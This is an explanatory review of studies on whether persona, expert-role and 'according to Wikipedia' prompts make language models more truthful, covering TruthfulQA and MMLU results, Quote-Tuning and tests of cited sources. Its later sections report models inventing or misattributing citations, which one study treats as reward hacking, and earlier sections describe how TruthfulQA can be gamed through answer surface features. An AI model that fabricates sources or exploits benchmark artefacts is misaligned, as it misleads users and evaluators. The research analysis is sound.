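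A prompt can raise truthfulness scores without describing a speaker. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) reports that adding emotional phrases to the prompt improved truthfulness by 19% and informativeness by 12% on average across ChatGPT and two smaller models. These figures use the best result among the phrases tried, so they overstate the gain from a typical phrase.

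### TruthfulQA in 2025 and 2026

All of these models are now old, and developers now use training to get much of the effect of a careful-speaker prompt. By 2021, Anthropic had trained the effect of a prompt for "helpful, honest, and harmless" answers into a model's parameters. Lin and colleagues list that model among several that did markedly better than GPT-3.

By January 2025, larger models were no longer less truthful. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) reported that the most capable models now often scored highest, and that the best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, was probably close to human level. Base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which Evans and colleagues take as a sign that post-training makes models substantially more truthful.

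These results come from a multiple-choice version of the test. The original multiple-choice version set one correct answer against four or five wrong ones, many of them paraphrases of each other. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple procedure could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. Evans and colleagues responded by pairing each correct answer with a single wrong one. Models scored similarly on both versions, so most had probably not been exploiting the flaw.

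The new version can still be gamed. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. Without using the questions, it sorted true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negations were the most useful feature, and 25% of the true answers open with one, compared with 6% of the false ones. A prompt for a "careful" speaker could therefore raise a model's score on this version by making it reject more claims, even if it judged none of them better. The pattern is partly legitimate, however, because "no" is often the right reply to a misconception.

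Namjoo and colleagues also trained nine classifiers on these answers, each built on a different language model. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations and hedges and the true one was a plain assertion. Five scored below 50%. This adds to the suspicion that fine-tuning on true TruthfulQA answers partly teaches a model to contradict the question. The prompt experiments of 2021 and 2022 do not have this flaw, because the models wrote their own answers.

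Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which their classifier does little better than chance. But cleaning can't undo contamination. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model may have been trained on them, and a model that has memorised the answers can give them without being prompted to answer as a professor. In *Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets*, Haimes, Philippon and colleagues wrote two new sets of similar questions to test whether GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 carried over to them. Their preliminary analysis suggests that it may have. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so this offers little reassurance about current ones.

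Some recent models still have room to improve. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), two open Chinese models from 2025 answered all 817 questions in their own words. An automatic judge accepted 533 answers (65%) from Qwen3 32B and 479 (59%) from the smaller Qwen3 8B VL as truthful and correct. The researchers then used accepted answers as examples in prompts meant to make censored models more honest. The examples helped, but most of the benefit came from filling up the prompt rather than from their content.

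There seems to be no published test of the Professor Smith prompt, or anything close to it, on TruthfulQA with a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence concerns expert roles. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that these roles lowered scores on a broad exam, with the largest drops in the models best trained to follow system prompts. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that they changed the style of open-ended answers more than their overall quality. Neither result suggests that the professor's title would help. The results also don't show whether the instruction to decline when uncertain would still reduce false answers, or how many useful answers would be lost.

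## Does telling a chat model that it is an expert make its answers more accurate?

Prompting guides often recommend giving a chat model an expert role that fits the question. The main experimental support for this advice comes from three studies published in 2023. Larger studies since then have mostly found that such a role changes factual accuracy very little and sometimes lowers it.

### Three studies in favour

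*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model of that year, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each prompt asked which answer the model would choose if it were, for example, a high school computer science expert. In all four groups of subjects, Vicuna scored highest as an expert in the question's subject, lower as an expert in a related subject, and lowest as an expert from another field.

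So the model responds to its role in a sensible way. But the study doesn't show whether the expert role works better than no role, because the baseline was four other roles: a student, an average student, a person and an average person.

Another experiment in the same study shows how much a role can lower performance. Salewski and colleagues had ChatGPT describe 196 types of car as people of different ages would, and removed the cars' names from the descriptions. A separate program then matched photographs of the cars to the descriptions. It was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old, and 54.9% when it wrote as a 20-year-old. ChatGPT had the same information about cars in both cases, but left most of it out when writing as a toddler.

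Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used much longer role descriptions in *ExpertPrompting*. For each request, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, first wrote a paragraph describing a suitable expert and then answered as that expert. When GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones, it rated the expert's answer better in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary one better in 23%.

However, GPT-4 was judging overall quality, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure accuracy separately. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words compared with 108, and models used as judges tend to favour long answers. The descriptions of the expert could even supply part of the answer. When the request was to describe the structure of an atom, GPT-3.5 first wrote that the expert understands the strong nuclear force, among other things. It then mentioned that force when answering as the expert,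 but not in its ordinary answer.

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the same technique on reasoning problems and found an average improvement in accuracy of only 1%. If the technique had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in five.

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reports the largest gains. Kong, Zhao and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 12 sets of reasoning problems. They wrote a role for each type of task, collected several replies in which ChatGPT accepted the role, and chose the most convincing one. They then put the role and this reply before every question. For arithmetic, the prompt said that ChatGPT was an excellent maths teacher who always teaches correctly, and the reply welcomed the student. They compared this method with asking the question alone and with adding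 "Let's think step by step" after the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the sets. The averages were calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Question alone | "Step by step" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Following coin flips | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Following swapped objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
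| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| General knowledge with reasoning (StrategyQA) | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| Average of all 12 sets | 67.9 | 76.2 | 80.6 |

The role beat the bare question on ten sets and roughly tied with it on the other two, but about four fifths of the total gain comes from the first three sets in the table. On these, ChatGPT answered the bare question without writing out any steps, and both the role and the "step by step" instruction could make it write them out. Steps help because each one becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. On the other nine sets, where ChatGPT already wrote out steps, the role added 3.2 points on average. Kong and colleagues conclude that the role indirectly triggers step-by-step reasoning.

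Their role for the coin task supports this reading. They told ChatGPT that it was a coin that always knows which side is facing up. The gain of 34 points probably came from the role explaining the task and leading the model to keep track of each flip. It can't have come from shifting weight to a better-informed source, because coins don't write text.

The algebra result is harder to explain this way, since ChatGPT already wrote out steps and the "step by step" instruction barely helped. In one arithmetic problem, ChatGPT without a role added 4 feet to 3 inches and got 7 inches, while as a maths teacher it first converted the feet to inches. Perhaps answering as a good teacher makes a model more careful. But the prompt also stressed correctness and included a hand-picked reply, so we can't credit the gain to the teacher's role alone.

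### A test of 162 roles

Zheng and colleagues compiled a list of roles comprising 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or boss. In the 2024 revision of their study, they tested each role on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects, using nine open chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The control prompt contained only the question.

None of the roles made answers significantly more accurate than a prompt without a role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy, as "ecologist" did for the small model Mistral-7B. Two of the Qwen2.5 models, including the largest model in the study, showed no significant change with any of the 162 roles. With this many questions, a single score has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the study could have missed a small benefit but not a large one.

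Matching the role to the subject helped slightly. Models answered law questions better as lawyers than as doctors, for instance, but across all subjects the advantage of a matching role over other roles was only 0.4 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues also found that prompts that gave the role to the model's listener, such as "You are talking to a lawyer", worked slightly better than prompts that gave it to the model. If roles worked by making the model speak as someone knowledgeable, the opposite result would be more likely.

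They looked for other features that might explain which roles did well, including how common the role's name is and how similar the prompt is to the question, but none explained much.

### Why the best role for each question proves little

Zheng and colleagues also calculated the score a model would get if someone always picked the role that worked best for each question. This score was significantly higher than the score with no role, which can give the impression that every question has a right expert to find.

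Chance alone produces the same impression. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering correctly with any given role, and that its answers with different roles are independent. With n roles, the probability that at least one of them leads to the correct answer is

P(at least one correct) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10% and n is 162, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁶², or 99.999996%, so a model that is wrong nine times out of ten with every role would look almost perfect. If the model guesses among four options, ten roles are enough to get 94%. The inflation is smaller in practice because answers with different roles are far from independent. A model that answers a question correctly in one role will usually do so in the others. But the inflation still raises the score even if no role has any real effect.

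Selecting the role that gives the correct answer also requires the answer key. A user who tries one role after another until an answer looks right has a similar problem, because they would need to know the correct answer to tell which role gave it.

Zheng and colleagues treated the figure as an upper limit, then tried to choose roles without the answer key. They used 70% of the questions to develop their methods and 20% to test them. One method chose the role most similar to the question. Another identified the question's subject and used the role that had previously done best on that subject. A third trained a classifier to predict which roles would lead to a correct answer. Most methods did only marginally better than picking a role at random, and on the largest Qwen model they did worse.

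On the same Qwen model, the third classifier had an F1 score of 0.77. The model probably answered many questions correctly in nearly every role, so predicting that most roles would work was usually right but didn't help anyone choose between them.

### Names, colours and other irrelevant details

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 roles with 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant" and with no role at all, to separate the effect of a role from that of rewording the prompt. The roles were a different set from Zheng's and included religions, political views and nationalities. The study tested seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on TruthfulQA, MMLU and a test of social bias.

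Scores for the 30 rewordings mostly stayed close to the score without a role, while scores for the roles spread much further. The largest gap was 38.56 points, between GPT-3.5 as an "asexual person" and as a "person with fascism ideology" on TruthfulQA. Averaged over the three tests, the gap between the best and worst role was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 but only 4.58 for GPT-4. These gaps somewhat exaggerate the difference between roles and rewordings, because the highest and lowest scores from 162 prompts will naturally lie further apart than those from 30. They also combine gains from good roles with losses from bad ones.

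Some of the rankings make sense. On MMLU, scores rose with the level of education in the role. On TruthfulQA, which has many questions about superstitions, the atheist role was among the ten best for every model. The asexual role was also among the ten best for every model, though it has no obvious connection to common misconceptions.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with three criteria: an expert role shouldn't lower the score, an irrelevant detail shouldn't change it, and more relevant expertise should raise it. They tested nine open models from 2024 against these criteria on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge.

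The first criterion held for 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Those figures include tasks with no significant difference, so expert roles improved far fewer. In the best case, a moderately specialised expert role improved Llama-3.1-70B on 37% of the tasks and harmed it on none. Very specialised roles made Gemma-2-27B worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as they improved.

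A general role such as "an expert in math" had no significant effect on average. The roles that helped were more specific ones that another model had written for each question. The examples used to guide that model suggest that these roles may have helped by hinting at the method. For a problem about the size of a pizza, the most specialised role was "an expert in computing the area of a circle", which indicates how to solve it. Another example, for a task that requires following a passage that contradicts real-world facts, described an expert in using information from the text even against prior knowledge, which is the instruction the task requires. A user who could write such a hint would already know a good deal about the solution.

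The effects of expertise were also small. Each additional level of specialisation raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, each level of education by 0.7, and each step from an unrelated field towards the right one by 0.2.

Irrelevant details could do far more damage. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, and the worst of these lowered scores by almost 30 points. The share of tasks with a significant change ranged from 14% (colours on Qwen2.5-3B) to 59% (colours on Llama-3.1-70B and names on Llama-3.1-8B).

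These figures use the worst name or colour for each task, which is the best-role fallacy in reverse. If twelve harmless names only add noise, the worst of them will usually appear to lower accuracy. A separate regression across models and tasks also found that irrelevant details lowered accuracy, so the effect isn't all luck, but a typical loss must be well below 30 points. In 3% to 14% of the tasks, even the worst irrelevant detail was better than none, so adding almost any line to the prompt seems to have helped on those tasks.

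The team tried to prevent the losses by telling the models to ignore attributes irrelevant to the task, or by having them answer first without a role and then revise the answer in the role. Both methods made the two largest models less sensitive to names and colours without cancelling the benefit of expert roles, but they tended to make the smaller models' results worse.

### When an expert role lowers exam scores

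In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) distinguish a role's effect on knowledge from its effect on style. They wrote each role in three lengths, from a few words ("You are a mathematician.") to a detailed paragraph of about 150 tokens. In their main MMLU result, accuracy was 71.6% without an added role, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. These figures probably come from Qwen2.5-7B, the only one of their models to score that high in the full comparison. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance can't easily explain the drop.

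The table gives MMLU scores, in percent, for all five small models in the full comparison. The last two are "reasoning-distilled", meaning they were trained on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | No added role | Role matched to the subject | Average of 12 roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
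| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Every model did worse with a role than without one. Matching the role to the subject made little difference for most models, and two did slightly worse with a matched role than with an average one.

Expert roles improved some other scores. When another model graded written answers from 1 to 10, detailed expert roles raised the grades by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science questions. With an expert role, an email requesting feedback gained a subject line, a politer tone and a list of specific points. The role of a "safety monitor" raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test.

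Hu and colleagues suggest that a role strengthens what a model learned in its later training as an assistant, such as tone, format and refusals, but interferes with its recall of facts it learned in the first stage of training. They add that a role both helps and harms most the models trained more heavily to follow system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Their explanation is a conjecture, since they didn't examine what happens inside the models, and several of their own results don't fit it well.

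According to their account, logical reasoning belongs to the first stage, so a role should make it worse, but the grades for reasoning rose by 0.40. Mistral's grades fell in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, where the account predicts a gain. Each category has only ten questions, and many changes are within the margin of error, so the grades are weak evidence for or against the account.

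Llama's large drop on MMLU also seems to involve more than lost knowledge. Its score in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, but a model that had only lost access to its knowledge would score near 25% by guessing among the four options. The study had no social scientist among its roles, so it used a description of a helpful assistant for these questions. It used the same description for the exam's miscellaneous subjects, where Llama's score fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. Perhaps the role made Llama more likely to choose certain answer letters. Hu and colleagues scored the exam by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, so such a shift would lower the score even if the model still had the knowledge to answer correctly.

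Part of the loss may also come from removing Llama's default system prompt, which the role replaced. Removing that prompt without adding a role lowered the MMLU score from 68.4% to 64.0%. Any role that replaces the default, expert or not, takes the model away from the conditions under which its developers trained it.

The two reasoning-distilled models gained from almost any role in the graded answers on reasoning, coding and science, and an expert role helped hardly more than an unrelated one. Hu and colleagues think the longer prompt triggers the extended reasoning these models learned in training. This resembles what Kong's roles did for ChatGPT. The same models lost accuracy on MMLU, where the scoring method doesn't let them write out any reasoning.

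The study also shows why grades from a model need checking. When Mistral judged its own answers to mathematics questions, it preferred the ones it had written as a mathematician in 68% of comparisons. An outside model gave the answers written as a mathematician a grade of 6.10, compared with 9.05 for those written without a role. For example, when asked for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but as a mathematician it wrote that nine outcomes add up to less than 3, when only one does.

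### Medicine and law

Expert roles seem especially attractive for medical and legal questions, where a mistake can do serious harm. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked more than 160 prompts by accuracy on the MMLU questions in four professional fields, averaged over seven models. Rank 1 is the most accurate prompt.

| Questions | No role | Matching roles, average rank | Best matching role |
|---|---|---|---|
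| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Computer science | 22 | 22.7 | 5 |
| Psychology | 3 | 1 (a single role) | 1 |
| Health | 1 | 58.6 | 4 |

One of the two law roles came first on the law questions, but the other must have come seventh, behind the prompt with no role. On the health questions, the prompt with no role beat all eleven medical roles. Their average was poor partly because the list included a veterinarian, an orthodontist and an optometrist, but even the best of them came fourth. Across the whole exam, the prompt with no role ranked first. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and choosing the best matching role after the test brings back the problem of the stopped clocks.

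*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* covers medicine and law with open-ended questions, which are closer to what patients and clients ask. It compares 38 roles, including a cardiologist and a corporate lawyer, with a generic expert prompt and with no role. A model graded the answers for accuracy, safety, clarity and depth of expertise. These grades can show whether an answer reads more like a specialist's, as the change in style reported earlier suggests, but someone deciding whether to trust a dosage or a filing deadline would need answers checked against a medical or legal source.

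### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the tasks explain much of the conflict between the results. Roles helped most when a model had to work through several steps and didn't do so by itself. They helped little or not at all when the model had to recall a fact and pick an option.

The choice of control matters just as much. An expert role easily outperforms an "average student" or two-year-old role, but improving on the question with no role is much harder. The measure can also change the result. If an expert role adds detail and polish, a judge that favors those qualities will score the answers higher, while scoring against an answer key gives no credit for them.

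Roles also affect some models more than others. GPT-4's accuracy varied far less with its role than GPT-3.5's, and Hu and colleagues found that roles affected Llama more than Mistral. But differences between models don't explain every conflicting result. Zheng and colleagues found that none of their 162 roles significantly changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU questions, while Hu and colleagues apparently found that a role of a few words lowered the same model's accuracy by more than three points. The two teams used different roles, prompt formats and sets of questions, and nobody seems to have established which of these caused the difference.

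Positive results continue to appear. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that combining a role with step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy across tasks and model sizes. Accuracy fell when "expert" was changed to "amateur" or left out, which suggests that mentioning expertise helped beyond the effect of adding text. Letting the model choose its own role often worked better for commonsense questions and reading comprehension.

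The researchers also ask whether role prompts still help models trained to reason without being told to. If a role mainly helps by making a model write out its steps, such models should gain much less from it than ChatGPT did in 2023. The two distilled models that Hu and colleagues tested provide only a partial check because they are small and date from early 2025. A better test would give a current reasoning model the same questions with an expert role, an irrelevant role of equal length, and no role, and let it reason before each answer.

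## Does naming a source, as in "according to Wikipedia", do better than naming a speaker?

In 2023, ChatGPT answered trivia questions more accurately when the prompt named Wikipedia as the source than when it named a Wikipedia editor as the speaker. It got 78.8% of the TriviaQA questions right with "Answer according to Wikipedia" and 73.2% with "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident in the following answer". It got 77.8% with neither line, so most of the gap comes from the editor line lowering accuracy. Weller and colleagues, who ran the comparison, mainly wanted to know whether an attribution prompt makes a model copy more of the text it memorised from a trusted source.

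### Measuring copied wording

They measured copying with the QUIP-Score, short for Quoted Information Precision. It takes every run of 25 consecutive characters in an answer, which is about five words, and gives the share of these runs that occur exactly in a chosen collection of text, such as Wikipedia:

QUIP = (25-character runs in the answer that occur in the collection) ÷ (all 25-character runs in the answer)

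Suppose Wikipedia contained the sentence "According to a superstition, breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck," and a model answered "Yes, breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck." The answer has 54 characters, so it contains 54 − 24 = 30 runs of 25 characters. The 51 characters after "Yes" match the sentence, which makes 27 matching runs. The score is 27 ÷ 30, or 90%, although the answer is false. The correct answer "Nothing, apart from the broken glass" would probably score 0, because the score counts only exact matches.

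To check the score, Weller and colleagues applied it to 1,000 Wikipedia articles, which averaged 99.9%, and 1,000 documents from a mixed collection of training text, which averaged 17%. So the score does measure copying, but it doesn't measure whether copying makes answers more accurate.

### Eleven additions to the same question

Weller and colleagues told ChatGPT to give a short answer and then an explanation. They checked the short answer against an answer key and measured copying in the explanation, so any quotation came too late to help ChatGPT find the answer. Besides TriviaQA, they used Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and HotpotQA, whose questions require two facts. The table shows percentages, with the prompts shortened. The HotpotQA score gives partial credit for answers that share words with the key.

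| Added to the question | Copied wording (Natural Questions) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8 | 77.8 | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3 | 78.8 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| Based on evidence from Wikipedia | 32.8 | 77.3 | 34.0 | 35.9 |
| Use only what can be attributed to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 76.6 | 33.9 | 36.2 |
| Use information from Wikipedia | 35.3 | 76.3 | 32.9 | 36.1 |
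| Reference Wikipedia | 34.6 | 75.9 | 34.4 | 35.9 |
| As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident | 33.0 | 73.2 | 30.2 | 35.3 |
| Go to Wikipedia and find direct quotes | 32.9 | 72.7 | 31.7 | 35.5 |
| I found results on Wikipedia, here's a direct quote | 33.8 | 70.1 | 27.6 | 33.1 |
| Don't use any information from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 76.9 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 75.8 | 31.6 | 35.0 |
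| Use information from GitHub | 28.2 | 74.3 | 32.4 | 33.7 |

"Answer according to Wikipedia" was the only addition that beat the bare question on TriviaQA, by one point. With about 7,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about one point. This wording was also the best of eight that asked for Wikipedia, so its true advantage is probably smaller than the table shows.

The name of the source clearly changed how much wording ChatGPT copied, but it affected accuracy much less. In the prompt "Use information from …", naming Wikipedia raised the share of copied wording to 35.3%, while naming Reddit lowered it to 26.5% and naming GitHub lowered it to 28.2%. ChatGPT scored 0.5 to 2.4 points higher when that prompt named Wikipedia than when it named either of the other sites, even though GitHub contains little trivia. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT scored about the same when told to avoid Wikipedia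 (76.9%) as when told to use only Wikipedia (76.6%).

Both requests for direct quotes lowered accuracy on all three tests, and on Natural Questions they produced less copying than a plain request to use Wikipedia. Perhaps they led ChatGPT to start a quotation instead of giving a short answer. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the key exactly, so a correct name inside a longer quotation would count as wrong.

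The editor line also did badly, but it is a poor test of naming a speaker. It is written in the first person as the start of an answer and includes a claim of confidence, whereas a persona prompt would tell ChatGPT to be an editor. The worst line in the table, "I found some results", is also in the first person, so that form may be why both did badly. A fairer test would compare "Answer according to Wikipedia" with "Answer as a Wikipedia editor". The attribution prompt might still do slightly better, since expert roles generally change factual accuracy little or lower it, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

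### Other models and other sources

The best evidence that an attribution prompt can improve accuracy comes from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Telling it to use only what can be attributed to Wikipedia raised its accuracy from 68.2% to 71.8% on TriviaQA, from 24.3% to 29.3% on Natural Questions and from 29.2% to 31.3% on HotpotQA. These gains are larger than ChatGPT's, and the prompt had not been chosen for this model.

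Some of the gain may still come from format. The answers in Natural Questions come from Wikipedia, so a model that writes names and dates the way Wikipedia does will match the answer key more often, even if it gets no more facts right. The scoring is so strict that two smaller models, Koala and an instruction-tuned GPT-J, got very low scores partly because they wrote "the answer is" before the answer.

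For models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, Weller and colleagues asked for the short answer without any label and added Wikipedia only when they asked for the explanation, so the label could not affect these models' accuracy. The study's headline increase of 5% to 105% is in QUIP-Score, a measure of copied wording. The 105% comes from FLAN-T5 XXL, an instruction-tuned Google model, whose score rose from 14.9% to 30.6% on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The study tested GPT-4 only on these questions, and its score rose from 21.0% to 24.7%. The only other measure on these questions was similarity to answers on Reddit, which doesn't show whether an answer is true.

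Weller and colleagues also tried two other sources on ChatGPT: PubMed, a database of medical research, and the US tax code.

| Test | Source named | Copied wording | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (questions about medical studies) | PubMed | 54.1 → 59.6 | 48.2 → 49.6 |
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | PubMed | 45.1 → 45.9 | 53.3 → 54.0 |
| MedicationQA (patients' questions) | PubMed | 36.7 → 39.6 | not scored |
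| SARA (tax cases) | US tax code | 4.4 → 13.3 | 52.0 → 55.0 |

ChatGPT copied three times as much of the tax code when the prompt named it, but got only 55% of the tax cases right. Each case asks whether a ruling follows from the law, so guessing would get about half right. On MedQA, ChatGPT failed to answer properly until the attribution prompt also reminded it that the question was multiple choice, so we can't credit the 0.7-point gain to naming PubMed alone.

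The Wikipedia prompt increased copying more in larger models. Among OpenAI's older models and the FLAN-T5 family, the smallest copied the same amount or less with the prompt, while the largest copied considerably more. The prompt also roughly doubled copying in FLAN-T5, which is trained to follow instructions, but hardly changed it in a T5 model of the same size without that training. This suggests that the prompt works largely as an instruction that the model has been trained to follow. Under the mixture account, a label could also work on a base model by making Wikipedia a more likely origin of the text, but Wikipedia articles don't usually begin with a question followed by an instruction.

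Models also copied more when the question and its answer often appeared together in the training text, and the difference was larger with the Wikipedia prompt. The prompt therefore has its strongest effect on questions about well-known subjects, which models are most likely to answer correctly without it.

### Copying more, inventing less and being right more often

Weller and colleagues tested whether answers with more copied wording contain fewer made-up claims. They divided answers to Natural Questions into four bands by QUIP-Score and checked 50 from each band against the answer key, its source passages and, when in doubt, Google.

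| QUIP-Score | Answers with fabricated content |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | 20% |
| 25–50% | 22% |
| 50–75% | 12% |
| 75–100% | 6% |

These percentages represent 10, 11, 6 and 3 answers. The counts are small, but a decline like this would be unusual if copying and fabrication were unrelated.

However, the decline is a correlation, and the finding about well-known subjects could easily explain it. A model has seen more Wikipedia text about Paris than about an obscure village, so it will copy more and make fewer mistakes when asked about Paris. Prompting it to copy more about the village may not make the answer more accurate. Testing that would require counting fabrications in answers to the same questions with and without the prompt, and Weller and colleagues don't report such a count.

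Even if copying did prevent fabrication, the prompt would prevent little of it. The score rises by 75 points from the middle of the lowest band to the middle of the highest, while fabrication falls by 14 points. At that rate, the largest rise in the ChatGPT table, from 32.8% to 37.0%, would prevent fabrication in fewer than one answer in a hundred.

An individual answer can also contain more wording from Wikipedia and still be fabricated and wrong. When asked what Smokey Bear says only you can do, the instruction-tuned GPT-J answered "Only you can see me". With the Wikipedia prompt, it answered "Only you can remember" and added an explanation with more wording from Wikipedia. Both answers are wrong, since Smokey's slogan is about preventing forest fires.

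A statement missing from Wikipedia may well be true. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked claims from model-written biographies against both the web and the person's Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia articles supported only about two fifths of the claims the web supported. A model that kept strictly to Wikipedia would have to leave out the rest.

### Training a model to quote

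Training can change how much a model quotes far more than a prompt can, so it should show more clearly whether quoting makes models more truthful. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for training models to quote, called Quote-Tuning. The method was mainly meant to make answers easier to check, since a reader can look up a quotation faster than a paraphrase.

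They started with 20,000 questions from Natural Questions and had the model answer each one 32 times. For each question, they picked two answers whose QUIP-Scores differed by more than 10 points but whose lengths differed by less than 10%. They then trained the model to raise the probability of the answer with more copied wording relative to the other. They did not check whether either answer was true.

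Quote-Tuning raised the QUIP-Score of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, from 34.9% to 54.5%. When asked who had won the most MVP (most valuable player) awards in American professional basketball, the original model named LeBron James. After Quote-Tuning, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, using wording from Wikipedia.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained model on TruthfulQA. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. For example, the model's answer to what color the sun looks from space changed from yellow to white. The share of informative answers fell slightly, from 92.0% to 89.5%. When asked whether rats are good at cooking, the trained model answered that it had no information about this.

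The five-point gain in truthfulness is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce with 817 questions, and automatic judges marked the answers. The trained model did slightly worse on four tests of general ability. It lost 0.7 points on MMLU and 1.1 points on school mathematics. So a 20-point rise in copied wording brought at most a modest gain in truthfulness and none in general knowledge. The prompt experiments raised copied wording by only a few points, so they were much less likely to show an effect.

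### Does the Wikipedia prompt work on newer models?

The only published retest seems to be by Zhang and colleagues, who included the strongest of the Wikipedia prompts as a comparison. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the prompt raised the QUIP-Score from 34.9% to only 36.2% and made answers about 12% longer. On the Reddit questions, the score rose from 26.8% to 28.0%, and answers grew by a quarter. They didn't measure how many answers were correct with the prompt. Nobody seems to have published a test of it on a model from 2025 or 2026, so its effect on the accuracy of current chat models is unknown.

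A prompt that names a source is limited by what the source contains. *LABEL* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models on drug knowledge without access to documents and sorted the questions by whether Wikipedia contains the fact. The 14-billion-parameter model was right 84.2% of the time when Wikipedia named the condition that a drug treats, but only 40.0% of the time when Wikipedia named a condition in which the drug is dangerous. Articles usually open with what a drug is for, but mention a danger once, in a warning. The second figure is imprecise because Wikipedia named only 40 of the 600 dangers in the sample. For the other 560, the model did no better than chance, and telling it to answer according to Wikipedia could hardly have helped, because Wikipedia doesn't have the answer.

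### Invented sources

An attribution prompt can also do harm by making a wrong answer look sourced. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) points out that people who ask what a source says may assume that the model has consulted it. But a model without a search tool writes "According to Wikipedia" the same way it writes everything else, by predicting likely words.

Nobody seems to have counted how often models attribute false claims to Wikipedia in response to such a prompt. The closest evidence comes from prompts that ask for references, which are easier to check because each names a particular work. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, medicine and science to twelve versions of open models from 2024. Some were base models and others had been trained further as assistants. One prompt contained only the question, and another also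 asked for at least two academic citations.

Among the models with further training, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with at least one bad citation from 34% to 74%. A citation was bad if the work didn't exist or didn't support the claim. Among the base models, the share fell from 9% to 1%, mainly because these models rarely cited anything. Longer answers explain only part of the rise, since asking for citations produced a rate 28 points higher than asking for an equally long answer. Under the scoring procedure that Naboulsi fixed in advance, this difference was 13 points.

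These rates are higher than an ordinary user would see, because a third of the questions were about works that don't exist, and any citation for those was bound to be wrong. The models also gave more citations per answer when asked for them, which made a bad one more likely. Telling the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation reduced the problem. Only 32% of answers then contained any citation, compared with 68% for the question alone.

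Commercial models have the same weakness. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten of them and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any. When the prompt did ask, between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the citations failed a search of three scholarly databases. The search was strict, and 71 of 75 sampled citations that narrowly missed the threshold for a match were genuine. Counting such near matches as real lowers the range to 9.3–23.8%.

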